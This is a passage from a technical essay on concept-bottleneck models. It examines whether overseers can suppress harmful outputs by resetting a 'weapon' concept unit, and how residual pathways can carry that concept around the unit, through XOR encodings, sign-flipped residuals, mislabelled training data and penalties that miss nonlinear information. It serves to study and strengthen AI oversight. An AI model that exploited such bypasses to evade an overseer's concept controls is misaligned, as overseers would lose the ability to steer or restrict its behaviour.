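the average number of nonzero entries in the learned style. Both blocks may then be larger than necessary. The proof compares a solution that copies content with one that stores the true style factors and fills the remaining entries with zeros. If there are d style factors, the second solution uses d entries. Vectors with at most d nonzero entries form a d-dimensional set, which has no room for d style factors and a content factor as well. The copy therefore needs more than d entries on some inputs and can't be the minimum.

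The researchers used 384 numbers for content and 128 for style, and replaced the count with the sum of absolute values, which is easier to minimise. For cats, the content is again the pose. Different draws of content barely changed the pose when the researchers left out the penalty, but pose and type of cat both varied when they included it.

In a concept model, the concept layer corresponds to content and the residual to style. Correct labels prevent a concept unit from becoming constant. But if annotators mark every fictional prompt as harmless, the weapon unit is always 0 on those prompts, so a residual containing s is trivially independent of it there.

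The sparsity penalty may not remove s in this case. Take the earlier example with one weapon concept c, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and one technical level v, and give the residual two entries instead of one. Storing (v, c) uses 1.5 nonzero entries on average and storing v alone uses 1, so the penalty removes the copy of c. But the single number (v + c)/2 encodes both v and c and also uses one entry. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes continuous factors. No continuous function can pack two continuous factors into one number without losing information, but one number can hold a continuous factor and a bit. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* itself lists text as a case that needs new theory.

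### From hidden factors to behaviour

A developer might rely on one of these theorems to claim that an assistant can use a request's purpose only through the weapon unit. That claim follows only if the theorem's assumptions hold for prompts, training reaches the solution the theorem describes, the recovered residual is independent of s, and the output has no other source of information about s.

### Do prompts fit the assumptions?

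The two orthogonality conditions use derivatives, which aren't defined for text because it doesn't vary continuously. A writer can replace "bomb" with "cake", but there is no halfway point between the two words. The developer could apply the conditions to the internal state h, whose values are continuous, but prompts up to a given length produce only finitely many states, and s still has just two values.

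Some theory covers discrete data. Squires and Ravikumar allow discrete concepts and noise in how the concepts produce the data, but a guarantee still depends on the developer's assumptions about both. Zheng and colleagues cite 2024 work that assumes concepts are linear in a model's representation and recovers them up to a linear transformation.

Even for continuous data, assumptions hold only approximately, and *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) shows that the guarantees of some theorems then fail. Several assume that the mixing function is piecewise linear, but piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, including one that scrambles the factors. The theorem may be correct, but a developer can't tell whether the data came from the true function or from a close approximation of one that scrambles the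 factors.

They prove that a different assumption is robust. A mixing function f is a local isometry if its matrix of derivatives Df satisfies

Dfᵀ Df = I,

which means that effects are orthogonal and also equal in size. If f is close to a local isometry, the data determine the factors up to a linear transformation and a small error. If the factors are also independent and non-Gaussian, the data approximately determine each one. This class is narrower than that of Simon and colleagues, who don't require effects of equal size, and text is unlikely to belong to it. Changing the purpose of a request might alter two words, while changing its tone might alter all of them.

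### Does training reach the right solution?

Buchholz and Schölkopf also tested what training does when the theory identifies the answer but other solutions fit the data almost as well. They generated data by rotating two Gaussian factors by an angle that depended on the distance from the centre, using a piecewise linear approximation. By an existing theorem, such data determine the factors up to a linear transformation. They then started a variational autoencoder at the correct solution. Training moved it away, to a simple rotation or reflection of the data that fitted about equally well. A developer therefore can't assume that training will find the correct solution, even when a theorem identifies it.

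Language models raise a further problem, because they learn to predict the next token and not to recover the factors behind a prompt. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models of exactly this type, in which the probability of token y after text x is

p(y | x) = exp( f(x)ᵀ g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x)ᵀ g(y′) ),

with the sum running over all tokens y′. Here f(x) is the final internal state h, and g(y) is the token's vector W_y. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every text, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear transformation turns the internal states of one into those of the other. The spanning condition is easy to meet, since GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 tokens and only thousands of dimensions.

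This is a strong result for real language models, but it does not determine the residual, even when labels determine the concept unit. Suppose model A computes the logit of some instruction-giving token as 2ĉ + r. Model B stores r′ = r + 5ĉ in its residual and computes the logit as −3ĉ + r′. The two logits are always equal, and the same adjustment works for every other token. For a weapon request with ĉ = 1 and r = 0.4, a reset gives different results:

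| Model | Residual | Logit before the reset | Logit after resetting ĉ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 5.4 | 2.4 | 5.4 |

The reset makes the token less likely to appear in model A, as the overseer intended, but more likely in model B. Both models have the same concept scores and the same probabilities on every text, and a linear transformation connects their internal states, as the theorem requires.

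Real models' output distributions never match exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that a near match guarantees much less than an exact one. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which is zero only for identical distributions, averaged over inputs. For any tolerance, they show that two models can be closer than that while their internal states are far from linearly related. They construct such a pair by rearranging the clusters of internal states, moving each token's vector along with its cluster, and then making the token vectors longer and longer. On each input, both models come to assign nearly all the probability to the same token, so their output distributions barely differ, but their internal states remain as different as before.

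The same holds for two models with nearly perfect loss on data where each input has one correct output. Training text mostly fits this description, since most long passages occur only once and so are followed by only one token. The problem also occurs outside constructed examples. Nielsen and colleagues found that image classifiers with similarly good performance had substantially different representations, apparently for a similar reason.

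They also define another distance, based on the spread of differences in log-probability, that does bound the difference between representations. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations. This is encouraging for large models, but standard language-model training minimises cross-entropy, which controls only the KL divergence.

An average can also hide large differences on rare prompts. Weapon requests could easily be as rare as one prompt in 10,000. If two models diverge by 5 nats (like bits, but with natural logarithms) on those requests and agree on all other prompts, their average divergence is only 0.0005 nats.

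These theorems also leave out the error that comes from finite data. Squires and Ravikumar work with whole distributions instead of samples, Zheng and colleagues assume unlimited data, and Buchholz and Schölkopf explicitly set finite-sample effects aside. The bound from Fokkema and colleagues applies only once the factors are separate. A developer therefore can't use these results to calculate how many prompts are enough to separate the residual.

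### Is the recovered residual independent of s?

Even the right factors can reveal s if they are correlated with it. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* avoids this only by assuming that the two groups of factors are independent. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* drops that assumption. This suits real prompts better, but the developer may then need a separate step to remove information about s from the residual.

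Approximate independence does have some value. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality implies that if r and the pair (s, ĉ) share I bits of information, replacing r with an independent draw changes the probability of any output by at most

√( I ln 2 / 2 )

on average over prompts. For 0.01 bits, this is about 6 percentage points. The bound also holds after the overseer resets the weapon unit, and it doesn't depend on what the final layer does with r.

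However, the average is again misleading when s is rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is a weapon request, s contains only about 0.0015 bits of information, so a residual with a perfect copy of s could pass a test that allows 0.01 bits. On a test set with equal numbers of weapon requests and harmless prompts, the same copy would contain 1 bit. A threshold in bits means little unless the developer also reports how common s was in the data.

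### Does the output depend on anything else?

None of these theorems restricts how the final layer uses the factors. Even with an independent residual, s can reach the output through other concept units that aren't clean, or through weights that vary with the input, as in Sawada and Nakamura's model. A final layer with the right concepts can also combine them wrongly, as Bortolotti and colleagues found.

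The theorem for next-token predictors also can't rule out a plan that the model forms before the concept layer and can still use at later tokens, because the theorem treats everything before the final layer as a single function f(x).

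## Penalties that push concept information out of the residual

A developer who can't count on a theorem can still measure how much the residual reveals about the concepts and train the model to keep that measure low. The training objective then has a third term,

task loss + λ · concept loss + μ · D(r, c)

where D is a measure of dependence and μ sets its weight. Steerling-8B's objective includes a term of this sort. The candidates for D differ mainly in how much a value of zero rules out.

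### Right angles and covariances

The weakest candidate is to penalise (k̂ᵀû)², where k̂ and û are the concept and residual parts that sum to the model's internal state. This penalty is zero when the two vectors are at right angles, but that doesn't limit the information the residual can carry. For example, if k̂ = (s, 0) and û = (0, s), the penalty is zero on every input even though the residual contains an exact copy of s.

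The next candidate, cross-covariance, looks at how the numbers vary together across inputs:

D(r, c) = Σ_ij Cov(r_i, c_j)²

For a yes-or-no concept, *LEACE* (2023) proves that if the value is zero, the average residual r is the same for s = 1 and s = 0, and no linear classifier on r can predict s with a lower loss than a constant guess.

A nonlinear reader may still succeed. Let k be a concept score with a standard normal distribution, and let the residual store u = k² − 1. Then

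Cov(k, u) = E[k³] − E[k] = 0

because positive and negative values of k cancel. Yet |k| = √(u + 1), so u fixes the size of k. If u = 3, for example, k must be 2 or −2, and only the sign is missing.

This matters even if the final layer is linear, because the step from logits to probabilities is nonlinear. Suppose r is 0 on harmless requests and either +4 or −4, with equal probability, on weapon requests. Its average is zero in both cases. If the model adds r to the logit of a token whose probability would otherwise be 1%, that probability rises to 36% on half of the weapon requests and falls to almost nothing on the other half. The token's average probability is then about 18% on weapon requests, compared with 1% on harmless ones.

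### Kernels and mutual information

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, extends covariance to nonlinear functions of r and c. For n examples, the estimate is

HSIC ≈ (1/n²) trace(K H L H)

where K holds the similarity between the residuals of every two examples, L holds the similarity between their concepts, and H subtracts averages. The value is large if examples with similar concepts tend to have similar residuals. The function that measures similarity is called a kernel. A linear kernel, which is just a dot product, gives back the squared cross-covariance. With some other kernels, including the Gaussian exp(−d²/2σ²) for two points at distance d, HSIC is zero only if r and c are independent. Such kernels are called characteristic.

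Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain why earlier kernel methods did not fully erase concepts. Those methods used a kernel to turn the representation into a long list of nonlinear features and then removed only linear information from the list, so another nonlinear function of the same features could recover the concept.

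The table compares the measures on four residuals, each of which reveals one bit. Here s is a fair bit, the concept units are accurate, and the Gaussian kernels have width σ = 1.

| Residual | Squared cross-covariance | HSIC, Gaussian kernels | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.0625 | 0.039 | 1 bit |
| s/100 | 0.000006 | 0.000005 | 1 bit |
| 0 if s = 0, otherwise +4 or −4 at random | 0 | 0.074 | 1 bit |
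| s XOR another labelled fair bit (the split) | 0 | 0.008 | 1 bit |

The second row shows that a network can nearly avoid either penalty by shrinking the residual a hundredfold, since a later layer can scale it back up. Rescaling r to a fixed variance blocks the simplest version of this, but r can still carry a small trace of s among larger variations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) points out that HSIC depends on the kernel and its width, while mutual information stays the same under any invertible change to the representation.

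HSIC detects the split in the last row only because its kernel compares the whole concept layer at once. HSIC would be zero for every concept if it were computed one concept at a time.

Penalising mutual information directly avoids the problem of scale, but the developer has to estimate it. One estimate, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB), uses a second network q that predicts the residual from the concepts:

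D(r, c) = E_pairs[ log q(r | c) ] − E_shuffled[ log q(r | c) ]

The first average is over residuals and concepts from the same input, and the second is over pairs shuffled between inputs. If q matches the true distribution of r given c, D is at least as large as I(r; c), so r and c are independent when D is zero.

If q is wrong, a D of zero doesn't show that r carries no information about s. Suppose q is a Gaussian whose mean and variance may depend on s. When s = 1, r is +1 or −1 with equal probability. When s = 0, r is 0 half the time and +√2 or −√2 a quarter of the time each. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1 in both cases, so the best Gaussian q is the same for both and D is zero. But the two sets of values don't overlap, so s can be determined exactly from r.

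### An adversary that reads the residual

Instead of fixing a formula in advance, a developer can train a classifier, called an adversary, to predict s from r while the encoder that produces r learns to make it fail. The adversary minimises its own loss L_adv, and the encoder minimises

L_task − λ L_adv

If L_adv is the cross-entropy in bits, then

I(r; s) ≥ H(s) − L_adv

where H(s) is the uncertainty about s before anyone looks at r. The two sides are equal only for the best possible adversary. An adversary that does no better than chance therefore proves independence only if no other classifier could do better, and a linear adversary can prove no more than a covariance of zero can.

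*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) showed that an adversary's accuracy can fall to chance while the information it was meant to remove is still present. Elazar and Goldberg trained networks on tweets for tasks such as predicting whether an emoji removed from the tweet was positive or negative, and used an adversary to remove information about the writer's race, gender or age. The data were balanced, so guessing was right 50% of the time. When the task was emoji prediction and the attribute was race, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, but a new classifier of the same design, trained on the same data with the encoder frozen, reached 56.0%. Across four combinations of task and attribute, new classifiers reached 56.0% to 63.1%, compared with 59.4% to 71.5% for networks trained without an adversary.

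Overfitting doesn't explain the gap, because fresh classifiers also recovered the attributes from the tweets used to train the encoder. Larger adversaries and heavier weights helped in some cases and hurt in others. Five adversaries at once brought the accuracy for race down to 54.8%, but with ten the network couldn't learn its main task. No method removed all the information about the attributes. Elazar and Goldberg advise developers to check the result with a separately trained classifier rather than trust the adversary's score.

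### Three penalties on image models

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* compares a cross-covariance penalty, the CLUB penalty and whitening, a layer that transforms the concept and residual units together so that no two of them are correlated. During training, the output network received the true concepts, so the task loss shaped only the residual. This excluded leakage within the concept units from the comparison.

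In CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, the task was to choose among 100 classes, and the labelled concept was one of 20 broader groups. Each group contains five classes, so guessing the class from the group alone is right 20% of the time. For the bird photographs, the researchers cleaned the labels by labelling every bird with the features that most birds of its species had. A strict bottleneck given the true concepts then classified 99% of the birds correctly, so the concept set was nearly complete.

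The researchers tested each model with its own predicted concepts, with the true concepts, and with concepts from another randomly chosen image. The last test resembles an overseer's reset. If the output depends on the concepts, wrong concepts should ruin it.

| Penalty | CIFAR-100, predicted concepts | True concepts | Random concepts | Birds, predicted concepts | True concepts | Random concepts |
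|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual at all | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Residual, no penalty | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Cross-covariance | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Whitening | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Mutual information (CLUB) | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.19 |

Without a penalty, random concepts lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only one percentage point, so an overseer who changed the concepts would have seen almost no effect. The two linear methods were no better. The cross-covariance formula may be part of the reason. As printed, it omits the terms with i = j, so each residual unit could copy the concept with the same index without being penalized.

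The CLUB penalty did much better, but it didn't make the residual independent of the concepts. The bird model still identified 19% of birds from random concepts, compared with 2% for a strict bottleneck. Since the bird concepts were nearly complete, most of what the residual contributed must have duplicated them. With the original, noisier bird labels, the same method scored 0.54 with random concepts. Those labels captured less information, and a penalty can only remove information that the concept labels capture.

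The penalty also lowered accuracy with predicted concepts, from 0.79 to 0.76 on the birds and from 0.72 to 0.67 on the knee x-rays. A knee model with no residual scored 0.69, so the penalised residual seems to have been useless there. But when given random concepts, the penalised knee model fell to 0.40, almost the same as the strict bottleneck's 0.39.

Replacing every concept at once can't reveal the split, because it also scrambles the second bit that the final layer needs to recover s. So a low score in the "random concepts" column is good evidence against a copy of the concepts in the residual, but not against every bypass.

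The researchers checked which measure best predicted accuracy with true concepts. On CIFAR-100, with residuals of 8 to 32 units, estimated mutual information accounted for 79% to 88% of the variation in this accuracy between models, and cross-correlation for at most 13%. On the bird dataset, neither measure was clearly better. The comparison somewhat favours mutual information, because one model was trained with the same estimator as its penalty.

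Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (*Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, 2026) extend the work to five datasets, including photographs of celebrities' faces. They find substantial overlap between concepts and residuals in standard models, and report that a mutual-information penalty restores reliance on the concepts without reducing predictive performance. This improves on the earlier experiments, which had losses of three to five percentage points.

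### An adversary in a language model

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* applies an adversary to text generation. The model is built on Llama3-8B, with a concept layer and an unsupervised layer side by side. A linear classifier g tries to read the concept from the unsupervised layer, whose training includes the loss

L_e = Σ_j p_j log p_j

where p_j is the probability that g gives to concept j. This loss is lowest when g considers all concepts equally likely.

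To test control, the researchers set one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, let the model write 100 tokens without a prompt, and had a separate classifier judge whether the text matched the concept.

| Dataset | Number of concepts | Success without the adversary | Success with the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
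| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 0.21 | 0.76 |

The paper describes success without the adversary as close to random. That fits the film reviews, but success on AG News and DBpedia was above the 25% and 7% that random choice would give. The concept units therefore had some influence even without the adversary, though much less than with it. Fluency hardly declined except on the film reviews, where perplexity (a measure of how surprising another language model finds the text) rose from 59 to 116.

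These are large gains for a language model of this size, but they don't show that the unsupervised layer contained no concept information. A unit set to 100 may overpower whatever that layer contributes. The adversary was also linear, so it could miss the kind of encoding in which r is 0 or ±4.

L_e also has a problem when a concept is rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is a weapon request and r is independent of s, an accurate classifier will give every prompt a 0.0001 probability of being a weapon request. L_e rewards a probability of one half, so it keeps pushing the layer away from independence. In these datasets the concepts were about equally common, so this conflict did not arise.

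The paper also describes a chatbot with one pair of units for harmless and harmful queries and another pair for harmless and harmful replies. It detected toxic queries with 99.96% accuracy. Steering through the reply units worked 91% of the time. An overseer who wants the harmful-query unit to control the behaviour would need to test that separately.

### Exact linear erasure and what it leaves

*LEACE* removes linear information exactly, without an adversary or any gradient-based training. It changes a representation r to

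r − W⁺ P W (r − E[r])

W rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, this removes a single direction, so a residual of 500 numbers keeps 499 dimensions. This edit changes the representation less than any other linear edit that achieves zero covariance with the concept.

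In one test, the method erased gender from a language model's representation of short biographies. A classifier that predicted people's professions from the representation was right 77.3% of the time after the erasure, compared with 79.3% before it.

The same method can erase a concept from every layer in turn, which matters because a model may use s before the concept layer. *LEACE* does this for parts of speech. In LLaMA 7B, doing so raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect, so the model had depended heavily on part-of-speech information. But erasing s from every layer of an assistant would also leave the weapon unit with no linear trace of s to detect.

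The guarantee holds only for linear classifiers and only on the data used to compute the edit. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much information remains after erasure, using four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes. One attribute in each pair was the task and the other was the one to erase. On new photographs, linear classifiers recovered the erased attribute with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. Small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90, so the attribute was still present in a form that linear classifiers could barely use.

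*LEACE* anticipates this problem and conjectures that nobody can hide a concept from every nonlinear reader without damaging the rest of the representation, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a representation could hold the concept in encrypted form.

Newer methods target nonlinear information directly. Akbari and colleagues train a series of encoders to lower HSIC between the representation and the unwanted attribute while keeping it high for the task. Simai and colleagues build on the theorem of Shaham and colleagues and train an encoder e and a decoder d to minimise

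‖ x − d(e(x), c) ‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), c)

Both groups report better trade-offs between erasure and usefulness than earlier methods. Simai and colleagues also prove that if reconstruction is perfect and independence is exact, the representation keeps as much information about the input as any independent representation could. They say the proof doesn't show that training reaches this point.

### The price of independence

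Suppose that a penalty does work perfectly, so that r is independent of s. Let z be another fact that the output needs, such as whether the reply calls for technical vocabulary. Then

I(r; z) ≤ I(r; z, s)

= I(r; s) + I(r; z | s)

= I(r; z | s) ≤ H(z | s)

where H(z | s) is the uncertainty about z that remains once s is known. The third line follows because I(r; s) is zero. If z is a fair bit that agrees with s 90% of the time,

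H(z | s) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so r alone can hold at most 0.47 of z's 1 bit.

The actual maximum is lower still, at 0.2 bits. A value of r can determine z only if z is the same whether s is 0 or 1, so z and s must disagree on half of the prompts with that value. They disagree on only 10% of all prompts, so at most 20% of prompts can have such values. Values that only shift the odds of z do not raise the maximum. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies this maximum in general and gives an erasure function whose output is exactly independent of the concept. The function requires a representation with finitely many possible values and a known distribution, which may be hard to estimate from few examples.

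The model as a whole can avoid this loss, because the final layer also receives ŝ. If r stores z XOR s and the weapon unit is accurate, the final layer recovers z as r XOR ŝ:

| s | z | r = z XOR s | z recovered | z recovered after resetting ŝ to 0 | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 45% |

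The residual is 1 on 10% of prompts whether s is 0 or 1, so it is independent of s, and the model always recovers z correctly. But when an overseer resets the weapon unit on a weapon request, the model's value of z always flips, so requests that called for technical vocabulary get a plain reply, and the few that did not call for it get a technical reply.

Some side effect is unavoidable, as in the earlier example of chemical terms. With any independent residual that allows perfect recovery, a reset lowers the share of weapon requests with z = 1 from 90% to 10%, so z changes on at least 80% of them. Storing z itself in r would avoid this, but r would then contain 0.53 bits about s, and the final layer could predict s with 90% accuracy.

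Perfect reconstruction and independence do not guarantee exact steering, in which changing the concept leaves everything else unchanged. Simai and colleagues describe exact steering as a by-product of these two conditions, but the shifted residual also met both, and resetting the weapon unit still changed the technical level.

Marcou and colleagues conclude that a residual should neither duplicate the concepts nor be independent of them, because correcting a concept wouldn't update an independent residual. That is reasonable if the overseer wants corrections to improve predictions, but the concept information left in the residual could still bypass the concept layer.

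Labelling z reduces the conflict. Once z has its own accurate unit, the model no longer needs r to supply z, and r only has to be independent of s and ŝ *given* z. The residual z XOR s fails this requirement because it carries 0.47 bits about s given z. He et al. prove that independence and conditional independence conflict more generally. If z and s are associated, and r is independent of s but still informative about z, then r must carry some information about s among inputs with the same z.

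They tested the choice on 19,237 chest x-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. A collapsed lung was visible in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. Erasing the tube with LEACE across all images lowered a linear classifier's AUC for the diagnosis from 0.91 to 0.73. A small neural network's AUC fell by only 0.02, because LEACE had made the diagnosis harder to detect with a linear classifier without removing the information.

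He and colleagues then erased only the linear differences between images with and without a tube within each diagnosis. The linear classifier's AUC for the diagnosis recovered to 0.87. Among patients with the same diagnosis, attackers could detect the tube about equally well after either method, with an AUC of 0.77. This change therefore restored most of the lost accuracy without increasing this leakage, but it required labels for both the tube and the diagnosis, and neither method stopped nonlinear attackers.

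## Training the output to rely on the concept layer

Independence penalties are meant to remove concept information from the residual, r. Other methods leave that information there and train the final layer to take each concept from its own unit. If this training succeeds, a copy of the concept in r is harmless because the output doesn't depend on it.

The main obstacle is that concept units are sometimes wrong, so the final layer can lower the task loss by using any more accurate copy of the concept in r. During training, however, the developer can set the units to their labelled values, so that the final layer learns from units that are always right.

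### Random interventions

*Concept Embedding Models* (2022) introduced RandInt, a training procedure for models with two embeddings per concept. These are lists of numbers computed from the input, one for the concept being present and one for its being absent. The model passes on a mixture of the two, weighted by the concept's predicted probability. RandInt replaces randomly chosen probabilities with the true values. The embeddings also carry other information about the input, so each one is partly a residual path, and RandInt does not remove that information.

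The same paper warns that RandInt may not work as intended in other models. With two embeddings per concept, the task loss still trains the weights that produce the chosen embedding, but if a concept has only a single score, RandInt inserts a constant, so the task loss can't adjust the concept predictor through that value.

Later models vary the procedure. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies it to a model that learns how concepts vary together. For each training example, the procedure sets several randomly chosen concepts, updates the predicted distribution of the concepts and computes the loss. It repeats this several times and averages the results. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) still uses RandInt, but with concepts divided into sub-concepts.

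*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) criticises two assumptions behind RandInt: that people are equally likely to correct any concept, and that a wrong answer is equally bad however many concepts they have corrected. Its model learns to select which concepts people should correct, and its training penalises mistakes more heavily after more corrections. An overseer would certainly intervene on the weapon unit more often than on the home-repair unit. But a model trained to select the corrections that most improve its accuracy is unlikely to select a concept that matters for one prompt in 10,000, so the developer would have to set by hand how often the weapon unit is corrected during training.

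### A task loss with the true concepts inserted

Espinosa Zarlenga inserts all the true concepts at once and adds the resulting task loss to the usual objective. For a model with a separate residual, this gives

L_Y(f(ĉ, r), y) + λ_c · concept loss + λ_int · L_Y(f(c, r), y)

The last term, the intervention loss, differs from the first only in using the true concepts c instead of the scores ĉ, so it needs just one more pass through the final layer. Adding it to a concept embedding model lengthened training by about 10%.

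A small example shows when the extra term helps. Suppose the right output is the value of one concept, and the concept's unit is wrong on 10% of inputs. The final layer can follow either the unit or a copy of the concept in r. The last column is the first error rate plus five times the second, which treats λ_int as 5 and the error rate as the loss.

| The final layer follows | Errors with predicted concepts | Errors with true concepts inserted | Total |
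|---|---|---|---|
| The unit | 10% | 0% | 10 |
| A copy that is wrong on 5% of inputs | 5% | 5% | 30 |
| A perfect copy | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Without the intervention loss, either copy is better than the unit. With the loss, the unit is better than the imperfect copy whenever λ_int is above 1, but no weight makes it better than the perfect copy. The method therefore depends on the residual not containing a very good copy.

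### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's broader argument is that concept models need some leakage, and that it is benign if it meets the two conditions described earlier. Sufficiency means that the residual supplies what the labelled concepts lack. Localization means, in symbols, that

I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i)

Here C̄_i is the part of concept i's representation that an intervention overwrites, R_i is the rest, and −i stands for all other concepts. A copy of concept i in r violates this condition.

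A theorem in the paper connects the intervention loss to sufficiency. If the final layer is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach with the true concepts inserted is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The encoder can't change the first term on the right, so training can lower the loss only by increasing I(Y; R | C), the useful information that r adds to the concepts. The theorem can't establish localization because it assumes it. Adding a copy of C to R doesn't change the loss, because I(Y; R | C) is already conditioned on C.

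The paper's main experiment used photographs of 200 bird species. To make the concept set incomplete, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 7 of its 28 concept groups, or 22 concepts. One model was a strict bottleneck trained independently. The other, a leaky model, had the same 22 concept units plus 500 free units and an intervention loss with λ_int = 5. The strict model identified 47.6% of the birds and the leaky one 73.3%, though their concept scores had nearly the same average AUC (0.939 for the strict model and 0.937 for the leaky one). Correcting concepts improved the leaky model further, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the strict model with every concept corrected.

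Both models had a linear final layer, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model trained with the intervention loss shared 4.31 of these five with the strict model. Two strict models trained from different random seeds shared 4.45, while a leaky model trained without the loss shared only 2.01 with the strict one. Since the leaky models had 522 units, the higher overlap with the loss is good evidence that it moves the largest weights onto the labelled concepts.

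It is weaker evidence against a bypass, because many small weights can add up. Suppose the five largest weights are all 1, and each of the 500 free units holds a copy of the same concept with a weight of 0.01. None of the copies would be in the top five, but together they would have the effect of a single weight of 5.

### The simplicity-bias hypothesis

Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that simplicity bias leads the output to depend on the concept units, which the theorem doesn't explain. If a unit receives the true concept during training, the final layer can read the concept there, and the rest of the network only has to encode whatever else the task needs. The network could also encode the concept a second time, somewhere the intervention doesn't reach, and read it from there. That takes extra work for no gain, so training should favour reading the concept from the unit.

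Some evidence supports this. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network with no concept loss, but overwrote 22 of its neurons with the true concepts when computing the intervention loss. Setting those neurons by hand then improved the network's accuracy. The neurons' own values also came to predict the concepts, with an average AUC of 0.81. On several other image tasks, the intervention loss made leaky models respond to interventions.

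These results fit the hypothesis but don't rule out other explanations. The argument is also weaker for some kinds of residual path, such as a skip connection that reads the internal state h. The network computes its concept scores from h, so h already contains a second encoding of the concept, and the final layer only has to learn to use it.

### Correcting a unit and suppressing a behaviour

The intervention loss trains the model on true concept values. An overseer who corrects a unit's mistake also inserts a true value, but one who tries to suppress a behaviour inserts a false value, for example by setting the weapon unit to 0 on a request that seeks a weapon. The loss never covers that case. If the unit is already accurate, inserting the true value changes nothing, so the loss can't distinguish between the three residuals in the earlier example. To train on false values, the developer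 would need to know the right output for each one, which counterfactual pairs supply.

If the labels are wrong, the intervention loss can train the model to bypass the concept layer. Suppose again that annotators marked every fictional weapon request as harmless. Training with this loss then sets the weapon unit to 0 on those prompts and rewards the model for predicting the text that follows, including any working instructions. The final layer learns to get the user's purpose from r when the unit is 0, which undermines an overseer's attempt to block that information by resetting the unit.

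Average accuracy wouldn't reveal a bypass that happens only on rare prompts. The bird experiment measures accuracy over all test images, with people correcting randomly chosen concepts. If one prompt in 10,000 is a weapon request and the model bypasses the unit on every one of them, average accuracy changes by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is less than the 0.26-point uncertainty reported for the leaky bird model's accuracy.

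Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges legitimate safety concerns about leakage, such as failures on unfamiliar inputs and reliance on accidental patterns in the training data. The paper treats these as general problems of neural networks and doesn't try to refute them. Its results therefore show that leakage can be compatible with accuracy and useful corrections, but not that leakage is safe.

### When the residual meets unfamiliar inputs

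Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested the first of these concerns in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* by adding random specks to images and then correcting the concepts. In a strict bottleneck, correcting every concept brought accuracy on the noisy images up to its level on clean ones, because the final layer then received the same inputs in both cases. Concept embedding models remained much less accurate on noisy images even with every concept correct, a problem that tests on ordinary images would have missed. The noise had also changed the information that bypassed the concepts, and correcting the concepts did not undo that change.

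Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed embedding and adds a residual that depends on the input. It multiplies the residual by 1 − H(p̂), where p̂ is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p̂) is the uncertainty of that prediction in bits. Predictions tend to be less certain on unfamiliar images, which shrinks the residual. Training also drops residuals at random and includes a task loss computed with the true concepts and no residual. On one noisy animal dataset with an incomplete concept set, accuracy after interventions was up to about 48% better than for concept embedding models.

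This protects against uncertain predictions but not confident mistakes. If the weapon unit gives a disguised request a probability of 0.03, its uncertainty is only 0.19 bits, so the residual keeps 81% of its strength. Mislabelled training data would produce this kind of confident miss.

### The case for accepting some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's strongest argument is that few people would choose a bird classifier that is wrong more than half the time over a leaky one that is right on 73% of images and also responds to corrections. By the same reasoning, a strict language model that can't write a usable sentence protects nobody, because people will use another model, probably one with no concept units. A leaky model whose weapon unit catches many dangerous requests is an improvement on that.

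This is a good reason to use a leaky concept layer alongside other safeguards, but not to let a reply through because the weapon unit is low. The comparison also omits the options between a strict bottleneck and an unrestricted residual, such as removing only the information about s. Linear erasure reduced accuracy only slightly in the earlier test on biographies. Removing nonlinear information may reduce it more, but the choice is not necessarily limited to 47.6% or 73.3%.

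### Dropping the residual during training

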